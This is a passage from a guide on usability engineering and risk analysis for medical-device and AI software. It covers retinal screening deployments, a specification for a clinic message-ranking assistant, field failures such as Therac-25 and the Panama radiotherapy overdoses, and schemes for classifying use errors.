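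Lighting and internet speed belong under the use environment in a specification, and someone with a camera and a laptop could have checked both in a day at each clinic. The referral rule is harder to place because none of the IEC's six items clearly covers what happens to a patient after the device gives an answer, or when it gives none. For an AI system, the specification should list every possible output, including a refusal, and who has to do what after each one.

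The researchers changed the rule. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, so that a patient had to travel only if the specialist thought it necessary. This removed much of the burden without any change to the model. When the system worked, nurses could also identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede describes one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

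### An accurate model in a struggling service

Google ran this fieldwork alongside a formal study of the model's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The researchers compared both the model and these specialists with a reference panel of retina specialists.

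| Detecting sight-threatening disease | Model | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased cases found) | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy cases cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The model found more of the disease than the specialists did and raised no more false alarms. These results do not contradict anything the fieldworkers saw, because accuracy measures whether a reading was right, not how long the patient waited for it or how far patients who got no reading had to travel. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

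Of the patients screened, 31.5% received a referral. That includes people with disease or poor eyesight as well as people with ungradable images, so the figure does not measure wasted journeys. It matters for planning because, if Thailand met its 60% goal and referred patients at the same rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an appointment. A specification that describes only the screening room would omit this demand for appointments. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues conclude that large programmes must take workflows and local conditions into account.

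### Ungradable photographs in American primary care

Clinics outside Thailand also produce poor photographs. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports on a 2024 comparison by Temple University in Philadelphia, which found that 42.5% of retinal photographs from nine primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two specialty eye clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures at the primary care sites, while the specialty clinics had a photographer trained in eye imaging.

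The setting may not explain the whole gap, because 24% of patients in the specialty clinics had more than mild disease, compared with 13% in primary care. But this difference cannot explain why some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains.

Every camera operator had received training on the device, so a specification that said "trained operators" would have been correct but of little use. Madelyn Class, who led the study, suggested that some operators were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested, and proposed monitoring each one's photographs continuously. The user profile should therefore include the MHRA's questions about frequency of use and forgotten training, because an assistant who photographs two patients a month is a different user from one who photographs twenty a day, even if they attended the same course.

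### What later deployments did

Google later licensed its model to partners in India and Thailand, and reported in 2024 that the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings. Wang (2025), Google's director for Thailand, announced a plan to support about a million free screenings there over ten years. These numbers show that the service survived its early difficulties, but they don't include how many photographs the system still rejects.

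National programmes in richer countries have mostly fitted AI into a service that already worked. In Singapore's programme, software sorts the images and people remain part of the process, according to a 2026 review in the trade journal Retinal Physician. England already has a screening programme with trained human graders and quality checks. When researchers there tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screenings, the systems would have removed between 26% and 77% of cases from the human graders' queue. All eight had European approval, so a buyer could not judge from approval alone how much work a system would save.

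The same review cites a randomised trial in which young Americans with diabetes either had AI screening during their clinic visit or were referred to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the eye examination, compared with 22% in the second. Much of the value of on-the-spot screening may therefore come from sparing patients a second appointment, which the original Thai rule imposed on anyone with a blurred photograph.

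### A specification for a message-ranking assistant

In this invented example, four clinics share a team of nurses who answer patients' written messages, about 500 on a weekday. A minority of the messages describe an emergency, but the nurses have been reading them all in order of arrival. The clinics plan to deploy an AI assistant, built on a language model, that ranks the messages by urgency. A message is urgent if the patient needs care the same day, and the clinics want a nurse to open every urgent message within 30 minutes during working hours.

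The assistant may do the following by itself:

- read each message, along with the patient's age, diagnoses and medicines
- label the message urgent, soon or routine, with a one-line reason
- reorder the queue, placing any message it cannot rank at the top, marked "unranked"

The system cannot reply to patients, close messages, book appointments or change records. A nurse reads every message and can move it up or down. The clinics can list all their uses of the language model in this way because they use it for only one task, whereas the company behind the model could not list all of its uses.

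The IEC does not require manufacturers to record how they know each item in a specification. Adding a status to each assumption is an easy way to keep later readers from mistaking guesses for facts.

| Assumption | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 messages arrive each weekday | Known to vary | Three months of logs show 380 to 700, with the most on Mondays |
| Three nurses are on duty, each with six hours for messages | Known to vary | The rota shows only two nurses on one day in ten |
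| A nurse needs two minutes per message | Unchecked | The nurse manager's estimate |
| About ten messages a day are urgent | Unchecked | The nurse manager's estimate |
| The assistant cannot rank 5% of messages | Unchecked | The supplier's figure from another site |
| Patients are adults writing about themselves | Unchecked | Nobody has read a sample |
| Nurses work down the list from the top | Unchecked | Nobody has watched them |
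| Nurses read messages from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays | Checked | Visits to the team last month |
| The assistant cannot reply, close messages or change records | Checked | An administrator tried each action from its account |

"Checked" means that someone has observed or tested the fact, and the entry should give the date and place. A manager's estimate does not count, for the reason the MHRA gives about interviews. If something is known to vary, the clinics should record the range and plan for the worst case. They should check the remaining assumptions before release, starting with those that would do the most damage if wrong. Timing the nurses for an afternoon would be enough to check the reading time.

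These details matter because the nurses have little time to spare. At two minutes each, 500 messages take 16 hours and 40 minutes, and three nurses have 18 hours between them. If one is off sick, the other two can read only 360, and 140 messages wait until the next day. A full team would also leave 140 messages if each took three minutes. On a Monday with 700 messages, 160 go unread even if every other assumption holds.

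Staffing changes the consequences of a wrong ranking. If the assistant labels a message about a developing infection as routine, a nurse still reaches it by evening on an ordinary day with a full team, but it may wait overnight when only two nurses are working.

The 5% figure is equally open to doubt. If the assistant could not rank a fifth of the messages, roughly the share of photographs that the Thai system rejected, 100 unranked messages a day would go to the top of the queue. The three nurses would each spend more than an hour a day on messages placed ahead of the urgent ones.

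### Foreseeable misuse

People will also use the assistant in ways the clinics did not intend. ISO 14971 calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when a maker could have predicted it. The IEC tells makers to investigate actions they do not intend but can reasonably foresee, and the FDA's 2016 guidance includes use by people the device was not meant for.

The clinics can predict several cases without much imagination:

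- On a busy day, nurses read the urgent messages and leave the routine ones for tomorrow, treating the label as a decision that the patient can wait.
- A receptionist helps out by answering routine messages.
- Patients discover that the words "chest pain" bring a faster reply and use them for prescription requests.
- Someone having a heart attack writes a message instead of calling an ambulance.
- A manager sees that nurses now reach urgent messages quickly and cuts the team to two.

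The specification should list each as something that will probably happen, with a status like any other assumption. The clinics can look for the first by checking the existing logs to see which messages nurses leave unread on busy days. They can ask about the second in private interviews, where staff may admit to things they would not mention in front of colleagues. The risk analysis can then deal with the harm from each.

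On days with two nurses on duty, which the clinics' own rota shows is one day in ten, the nurses cannot read all messages the same day. Writing in the manual that they must would not make failing to do so abnormal use. Deliberately marking unread messages as read to meet a target is closer to abnormal use, but the clinics should first ask whether the nurses could have met the target.

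## Collecting past failures of device software in the field

The clinics in the message-ranking example predicted several kinds of misuse by thinking about their own staff and patients. Other failures are too strange to predict this way, but have already happened elsewhere. The IEC therefore tells makers to consider the known hazards of similar devices in the third step of the procedure, when they identify the hazards of a new one. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends the same.

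Testing cannot replace collecting past failures from the field, because small tests seldom reveal rare errors. If an error occurs once in a thousand uses, a test in which 15 people each do the task once has about a 1.5% chance of revealing it. Hospitals that use the device thousands of times a week will see the error regularly.

| Where to look | What a maker can learn there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
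| Recall notices | The fault and the correction, as the maker describes them | They appear only after someone has decided to act |
| MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems | Short accounts of individual events | Many lack basic facts, and few have independent confirmation |
| Investigations | The order of events, the working conditions, and tests that reproduce the failure | They are rare and usually follow deaths |
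| Court files | Sworn testimony and internal documents | Allegations are one-sided, and judges may seal the evidence |
| The maker's complaint files, sales staff and trainers | Difficulties that never became formal reports | Outsiders cannot see them |

MAUDE stands for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too, and patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

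### Therac-25: a fault that only fast typists met

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people. No official body investigated the accidents as a whole. Leveson and Turner reconstructed them in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), using public documents that included an operator's sworn testimony.

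The machine could treat patients with X-rays or with electrons. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, prepared a man for electron treatment on his back:

1. She typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays.
2. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. She finished within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets.
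3. The software checked for edits only during the first part of that delay, so it missed the correction. The screen showed electrons, and another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.
4. The screen showed "beam ready", and she started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 dose units out of the 202 she had requested.
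5. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused.
6. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help, felt a second one. She could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

The patient's prescribed dose that day was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later.

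The only explanation of Malfunction 54 available at the centre was the phrase "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The machine classed the fault as a low-priority pause, and in the operator's experience such pauses had never caused anything worse than delay. Strigini and Gadala worry about this pattern, in which users learn from earlier warnings to ignore the next one.

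AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. The centre began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, so slow, careful testing would have missed it. An AECL engineer who tried to reproduce the fault failed until Hager told him to type faster.

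By the IEC's definition, the missed edit was a malfunction, not a use error. Pressing "P" after a vague message was a use error, and the broken intercom was part of the use environment. A maker who recorded the accident only as a software bug would miss the lessons of the use error and the broken intercom. Leveson and Turner also point out that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the software's requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions.

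The same bug existed in an older machine, the Therac-20, where it had hurt nobody because separate circuits stopped the beam. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then gave no trouble for months. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing. They had occurred for as long as the university had owned the machine, but had looked like a minor electrical problem. A search limited to injuries would have missed them, so makers should also look at repair logs and harmless failures in related products.

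Hospitals had little chance of learning from each other. After a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985, her hospital asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it. AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the burn, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. But AECL had modified that same machine a few months earlier because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and a patient in Georgia had already sued. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. A maker's assurance that it knows of no other incidents is weak evidence, so a buyer should check court records and ask other customers.

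### Panama: a workaround that the software accepted

At Panama's National Oncology Institute, physicists used planning software from the American company Multidata to calculate how long each radiotherapy treatment should last. Staff placed metal blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and the physicists traced the outline of each block into the software. The software accepted at most four blocks when drawing a map of the dose, but one of the doctors wanted maps for treatments with five.

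At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found a method that seemed better, which was to trace all the blocks as if they were one, with one loop along the inner edges and another along the outer edges. This was also quicker, so they began using it for treatments with four blocks.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team to investigate in May 2001. According to its report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), the software gave an essentially correct treatment time if the physicist traced the two loops in opposite directions. If both loops went the same way, the software calculated that only about half as much radiation would reach a point ten centimetres deep, so it doubled the treatment time to compensate. The team got the same error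 with a single small block in one corner, so the number of blocks was not the cause.

When users entered the blocks incorrectly, the software gave no warning, and the diagram of the blocks looked the same as after correct entry. The manual limited users to four blocks but did not explain how to trace them. It also stated that the direction of an outline made no difference, which was true for a single block traced in the normal way.

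The staff used the new method on 28 patients without first checking a treatment time by hand or measuring a dose in a water tank. Nobody wrote the method down, so the staff drew the loops differently for different patients.

Several checks failed to reveal the problem:

- Two physicists signed each patient's chart, but they checked only that someone had copied the computer's figures correctly.
- In November 2000, doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients and asked the physicists to review the charts. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they again took the calculated times as correct.
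- In February 2001, outside auditors tested the software with open fields, a wedge filter and one block, and the measured doses were within 2.1% of the prescription. They did not know about the new method, so they did not test it.

The use environment made the error harder to discover. The institute gave external radiotherapy at one hospital and followed up patients at another, usually with a different doctor from the one who had prescribed the treatment. A single machine was used to treat patients from six in the morning until nine at night. The physicists identified the error in March 2001.

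Eight of the 28 patients had died by the time the IAEA team arrived. Borrás (2006), in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, reports that 23 had died by September 2005, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation. She was the lead physicist in a separate investigation by the Pan American Health Organization, which calculated that the first patient to die had received 94 gray instead of the prescribed 40.

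Multidata's manual made users responsible for verifying results independently. In 2004, a Panamanian court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison, and they appealed. The FDA had also acted to stop Multidata from making and distributing radiotherapy devices in the United States.

A maker could call the physicists' deliberate workaround abnormal use only if no reasonable change to the interface could have prevented it. The IAEA team recommended an on-screen warning whenever a user departs from the instructions, which suggests that Multidata could have done more. Operators of AI systems should expect similar workarounds wherever a limit gets in the way of legitimate work, and find out how the system responds to them.

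### Infusion pumps: wrong numbers that look right

An infusion pump delivers a drug at a rate that the user enters. The death of Denise Melanson, mentioned earlier, shows how a wrong entry can go unnoticed even when people check it. The correct rate was 1.2 millilitres an hour, but the nurse did not divide by 24 and got 28.8. The drug label also gave the volume for a whole day, 28.8 millilitres, so when she checked her answer against the label she found the number she expected. A second nurse's check also missed the mistake, and the pump accepted the rate.

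Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and makers carried out 87 recalls. In April 2010 the agency began an initiative to make pumps safer, saying that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering. Its examples included screens that did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and "key bounce", in which a pump registered one keystroke as several, so that a user who entered 10 got 100.

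Key bounce is a malfunction and typing an extra zero is a use error, but either can leave a pump set to 100 instead of 10. An investigator who sees only the final setting could easily blame the nurse. To tell the two apart, the investigator would need the pump to record each keystroke as well as the number it accepted. Similarly, when an AI assistant acts on a misread instruction, the operator needs a record of both what the user typed and how the system interpreted it.

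The 2010 initiative asked makers to do more before selling a pump, including analyzing its risks more fully. The FDA was using the accumulated reports to change what it expected of the next devices, which is the purpose of the known-problems search.

### Diabetes apps: a phone that silences the alarm

Many people with diabetes wear a glucose sensor that sends readings to a phone app, which sounds an alarm when their blood sugar becomes dangerously high or low. In February 2025, the FDA warned that some users were not receiving or hearing these alarms, despite believing they had set them up correctly. The agency said that missed alarms may have contributed to serious harm, including severe low blood sugar and death.

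The causes were mostly ordinary features of the phone. A user might turn on a "do not disturb" mode or refuse the app permission to send notifications. Connecting headphones or a car's audio system could change where the sound came out. An update to the phone's operating system could alter the settings, and the phone could put an app to sleep if the user had not opened it for a while. The FDA advised users to check their alarm settings at least once a month, and after an update or connecting a new accessory.

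In such a case, the sensor can be accurate, the threshold can be right, and the patient's body can behave as it did in the maker's tests. But the phone company has changed the use environment, perhaps overnight, so the maker's earlier evidence no longer covers the product the patient is using. A monitor for dataset shift would detect nothing unusual in the glucose readings.

A maker should therefore look beyond similar medical devices. Someone designing a glucose app can learn about silenced alarms from complaints about alarm clocks, messaging apps or the phone itself. The hospital in the earlier example could likewise look at complaints about its tablet and ask what happens to the alert's volume after an update.

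### What reports on machine-learning devices contain

Systematic reviews now exist for devices that use machine learning. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about 25 devices that the FDA received between January 2015 and October 2021. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses.

Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 218 of the 266 reports (82%). In 203 of these cases the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical and other equipment failures such as a broken part or a scan that stopped halfway. Only 15 reports, about 6% of the total, involved data that reached the device in a faulty state, so the 82% figure is not strong evidence about poor inputs to algorithms. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, so the percentages reflect problems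 with that machine more than problems with machine learning. The reviewers traced 25 reports mainly to errors by an algorithm.

Use problems made up only 7% of the reports but were much more likely to involve harm:

| | Reports | Reports with harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Device problems | 248 | 33 | 13% |

The ratio of the two shares is 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few use problems. Selective reporting is a more serious possibility. A hospital has a clear reason to report a scanner that breaks, even if nobody is hurt, but may not report a harmless slip by a user. If hospitals had left 20 harmless use problems unreported, the true share of use problems that involved harm would be 10 in 38, or 26%, and the ratio would fall to about 2.

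The individual accounts are more useful to a designer than the ratio. In one, a radiotherapy planner working at home on a small laptop screen during the pandemic shifted the target area with a stray click. A colleague missed the change in review, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. The algorithm and the patient were as expected, but the planner was no longer at a hospital workstation.

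Five other reports concerned a heart monitor sold directly to the public. It could detect certain irregular rhythms but not a heart attack, and its labelling said so. Five people having heart attacks used it and got the result "normal sinus rhythm", meaning a regular heartbeat. One of them delayed seeking care. The maker attributed these events to use error. They may fit the definition of use error, but the design problem remains, because a frightened person with chest pain will probably read "normal" as good news whatever the label says.

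In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices in their sample, more than for any other kind of problem. Software problems were next, with 11. They conclude that deviations in use most often triggered recalls, but their data show only that a device had both a recall and a report of a usage problem, not that one led to the other.

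Researchers disagree on how common use errors are. *Incidence and root cause analysis of near‐miss events* cites a World Health Organization figure that about a third of the more than 90,000 device-related errors reported in the United States in 2000 were use errors. That is far more than the 7% among machine-learning devices. However, the two figures cover different devices, and different people sorted the reports. Manufacturers had submitted 241 of the 266 machine-learning reports.

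### TruDi and the missing number of operations

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021 to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate a path between two points. According to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, the FDA had received eight reports about the device before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and has received at least 100 since. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

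Two patients who had strokes after surgeons injured an artery are suing. One suit alleges that Acclarent, which sold the system, accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, and a court order protects some of the evidence.

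The increase from 8 to 100 reports looks decisive, but the number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = number of uses × probability of a problem per use × probability that someone reports it

The product of these quantities rose by a factor of at least 12.5. If surgeons performed four times as many operations with TruDi after the change, and each problem was three times as likely to be reported, reports would have risen twelvefold with almost no change in safety. If the number of operations and the reporting habits stayed the same, problems became at least 12.5 times as frequent per operation. Reuters does not give the number of operations, so its figures cannot show which explanation is closer to the truth. Lawsuits and news coverage may also lead more people to report problems.

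Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was. Locating instruments is the basic function of a navigation system, with or without AI, so even a proven rise in the injury rate would not show whether the new software had caused it. Investigators would also need to know which software version and features each surgeon was using.

Researchers can sometimes obtain the missing denominator. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel that protects the rectum during prostate radiotherapy, used yearly US sales figures supplied by the manufacturer. Sales only approximate use, but they let researchers compare reports per unit sold from year to year. An operator of an AI system is in a better position because it can usually count every use from the system's logs.

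The lack of a denominator matters less when a maker is only looking for hazards. A single believable account of a silenced alarm shows that phones can silence alarms, and the maker can add this to its list of hazards without knowing how often it happens. But the maker cannot treat a small number of reports as proof that a product is safe. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heart-monitoring platform with only two reports, both describing emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

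### What the reports leave out

Even a careful reader often cannot tell from a report whether AI contributed to an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports on devices that use AI or machine learning. AI may have contributed to the event in 108 of them (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to judge.

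Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and measured how often basic facts were missing:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

These gaps especially hinder a search for failures caused by the use environment, because the location and the reporter's job would distinguish a night ward from a day ward, or a specialist from a trainee. The written account may still describe the setting, but someone has to read every report to find it.

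The categories can also mislead. Both deaths in this sample involved users of a blood glucose monitor, and the person who reported each death did not blame the device. Many reports filed as malfunctions of the same monitor described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A designer who searched only for reports labelled as use errors would miss these.

Some failures never produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program that doctors find useless and ignore. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has a duty to report the problem, although the hospital is not getting what it paid for. Their other example is a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. An 80% chance allows for a healthy patient, so no single prediction is clearly wrong, and the error shows up only when someone looks at the whole group.

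Analysts also disagree about which products to count. The review of 266 reports left out blood glucose meters because it found no evidence that the meters themselves used machine learning. In the later study, 275 of the 943 reports were about a glucose monitor. Reuters, using the FDA's list of AI devices, found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Much of the difference between these totals comes from the choice of products and years, so the totals don't show a trend.

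Searching outside the United States is harder still. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed databases from 20 regulators and found that most did not mark which devices used AI. Product names varied between countries, and regulators usually kept approvals, adverse events and recalls separately. To find AI devices anyway, they looked up the product codes of devices they already knew, then screened everything else with the same codes. They also tried to sort the adverse event reports automatically, but the results were not accurate enough.

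### A search for the message-ranking assistant

The four clinics probably won't find their assistant in MAUDE, and most AI products outside medicine have no equivalent database. The clinics can still ask the supplier for its list of known faults, speak to nurses at another site that uses the product, and read their own help-desk records for the existing message system. They should ask specifically about workarounds, since the Panamanian auditors were never told about one.

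They can also borrow mechanisms from devices that look nothing like theirs:

| Past failure | How it could happen at the clinics | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25: the software missed a fast edit | A nurse moves a message while the assistant is still ranking, and the screen shows a change that the system never saved | Move messages quickly on a busy queue, then reload the page |
| Panama: the software accepted a workaround | A receptionist combines messages from a mother and her child, and the assistant ranks them using only the mother's records | Enter a combined message and see whether the assistant marks it "unranked" |
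| Infusion pumps: a wrong entry went unchallenged | A nurse chooses "routine" from a menu when she meant "urgent" | Watch nurses relabel messages at normal speed |
| Diabetes apps: an update changed the phone's settings | An update to the records system puts the list back in order of arrival | Install the update on one computer and look at the order |

For each entry, the clinics should record where the original failure happened, who was using the system, what the screen showed and how anyone found out. They should also note how good the evidence is, because a failure that investigators reproduced deserves more confidence than an allegation in a lawsuit. If the supplier says it has never heard of a problem, the clinics should record that too, with the date and the name of the person who said it.

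## Classifying possible use errors and ranking their harm

The four clinics planning the message-ranking assistant now have a list of foreseeable misuse and of failures seen in other devices. Some entries describe what a person might do, others describe what might happen to a patient, and they are not in order of priority. The clinics can first sort the possible use errors by cause, which usually suggests the remedy and may reveal errors they had missed. They can then rank the errors by potential harm.

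### One unread message, classified four ways

Suppose a patient who had surgery last week writes to ask when his stitches should come out. In the fourth line he adds that the wound feels hot and he has been shivering since last night. The assistant labels the message "routine" and gives the reason "question about stitches". At half past five, a nurse with sixty messages left reads the label and reason and leaves the message until the next day. By morning the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

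Device makers often divide each step of a task into perception, cognition and action. The IEC's guidance on IEC 62366-1 includes this method, called PCA analysis, and the FDA described the same division in 2016. Information may be hard to notice, or the user may misinterpret it, do the wrong thing or act at the wrong time. The nurse made a perception error if the queue showed only the first line of each message, so that she could not see the word "shivering". She made a cognition error if she took "routine" to mean that someone had judged the patient fit to wait, and an action error if she meant to open the message but clicked past it.

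The psychologist James Reason sorted errors by intention instead. As *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* summarises his scheme, slips and lapses are actions that do not go as planned, while a mistake is an action that follows an inadequate plan. A violation is deliberate. The nurse did what she meant to do, so this was not a slip. She made a mistake if she believed the label was a safe guide, but she committed a violation if she knew that nurses must read every message the same day. The system's logs would look identical in both cases, so someone has to ask her what she knew. A clearer label might prevent the mistake, but it would do little to prevent a violation caused by having sixty messages left at half past five.

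*What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* sorts errors that nursing staff described into Reason's classes: 16 slips and lapses, five mistakes and one violation. People may be more willing to admit a slip than a broken rule, so the true share of violations could be higher. One nurse remembered seeing that a patient was on codeine, but out of habit gave him co-codamol, which he had been taking until a recent change. Some errors in *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* fitted more than one of Reason's classes, so a design team shouldn't spend long arguing over which class is right.

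Reason built on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), had designed a control room for a nuclear reactor. Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, happens without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, people apply a stored rule to a familiar situation. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so people have to reason from their understanding of how things work.

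The nurse's error was probably rule-based, in that the word "routine" triggered the rule that routine messages can wait. Rasmussen used testimony from operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted in 1979, to show how hard it is to stop looking for a rule. One operator had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure that covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another recalled that the staff were still trying to find the right procedure, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

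The level can also change with practice. A new nurse may think about each label at first, after a month apply a rule, and after a year click past routine messages without noticing them. A test with new users could therefore miss the errors that experienced users make.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined use of automation as voluntarily switching it on or off, misuse as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting it. They defined abuse as designers or managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on people's performance. The nurse's reliance on the label was misuse. If the managers introduced the assistant without checking whether the nurses had time to read 500 messages, that was also abuse, and it happened months before the patient wrote.

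| Scheme | What the analyst asks | The unread message | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, cognition, action | At which point did the step go wrong? | Perception or cognition, depending on what the screen showed | Finding the part of the interface to change |
| Reason | Did the user intend the action, and did it knowingly break a rule? | Mistake or violation | Choosing between a redesign and a change in workload or rules |
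| Rasmussen | How much conscious thought was involved? | Rule-based, perhaps skill-based later | Predicting how errors change with experience |
| Parasuraman and Riley | Did people rely on the automation too much or too little, and who introduced it? | Misuse by the nurse, perhaps abuse by managers | Including decisions made before anyone used the system |

The schemes disagree most if the nurse knowingly broke the rule. She noticed the label, understood it and did what she intended, so an analyst who looked only for failures of perception, cognition and action might find no error. Reason would call it a violation. It fits "misuse" poorly, because Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe misuse of automation as inadvertent. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course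 for 24 hours and ran aground. In ISO 14971, by contrast, foreseeable misuse can be deliberate. A team that uses the word should say which meaning it intends.

### Who decides that a use was abnormal?

A violation is a use error if a further reasonable change to the interface could have prevented it, and abnormal use if not. The objection to this rule is that the maker applies it to its own product. A supplier that classes the nurse's decision as abnormal use does not have to redesign the queue or include the scenario in its usability tests. The supplier also judges which further changes would have been reasonable, and it would have to pay for them.

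No maker can design against every saboteur, so some limit is necessary. But a medical device maker may have to defend its classification to a regulator, while most suppliers of AI office assistants will never have to.

One way to test a classification is to ask how many people do the same thing. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* separates routine violations, which are habitual and usually tolerated, from exceptional ones, which colleagues do not commit and leaders do not condone. If most nurses leave routine messages unread on busy days, workload explains this better than any one nurse's character, and the supplier could have discovered the habit by watching them work. A routine violation should therefore count as a use error unless the supplier can show what it tried in order to prevent it and why nothing more was reasonable.

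The clinics can also change the rota and the response targets, which the supplier cannot. They may be able to prevent an act that the supplier rightly classes as abnormal use, so they should ask which acts the supplier excluded as abnormal and include them in their own analysis.

### Errors particular to AI systems

None of the four schemes was designed for language models, but specialists have so far extended the existing procedure instead of replacing it. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024), a position paper by specialists from companies including Siemens Healthcare, Philips Healthcare and Stryker, goes through IEC 62366-1, adds the factors specific to AI, and ends with a step-by-step guide. BSI's notice of the planned Part 3 of the standard describes its purpose in almost the same words. A team can therefore keep its existing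 analysis and add the errors that AI makes more likely.

Leaving out context is one possible use error, and it was common in the British chatbot experiment. An infusion pump can require a nurse to enter the patient's weight before it starts, but a text box accepts whatever someone types. In Reason's terms, an incomplete description is usually a mistake, because the person describes the problem as planned but doesn't know what to include. In Rasmussen's terms, it is a knowledge-based error, which more practice with the screen won't fix.

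Users can also misread a confident answer. The assistant writes its one-line reasons in the same tone whether the message was clear or ambiguous, so a nurse has no cue to check the ambiguous ones more closely. The heart monitor that reported "normal sinus rhythm" to people having heart attacks caused a related error. The result correctly described their heart rhythm, but they wanted to know whether anything was wrong with their hearts.

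A third error is trusting a system in situations where nobody has tested it. When a photograph was very poor, the eye-screening system in Thailand gave no reading, so nurses could not rely on one. But a language model will usually give a fluent answer about a baby even if its supplier tested it only on adults, and the nurse may have no way to tell that the answer is less reliable.

These are all forms of relying too much on the system. Relying on it too little can be just as dangerous, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse commonly to false alarms. Designers often choose how sensitive an alarm should be without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose that 5 of a day's 500 messages are urgent, and that the assistant labels 95% of these correctly but also labels 5% of the other 495 "urgent":

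- correct urgent labels: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 a day
- false urgent labels: 495 × 0.05 = 24.75 a day
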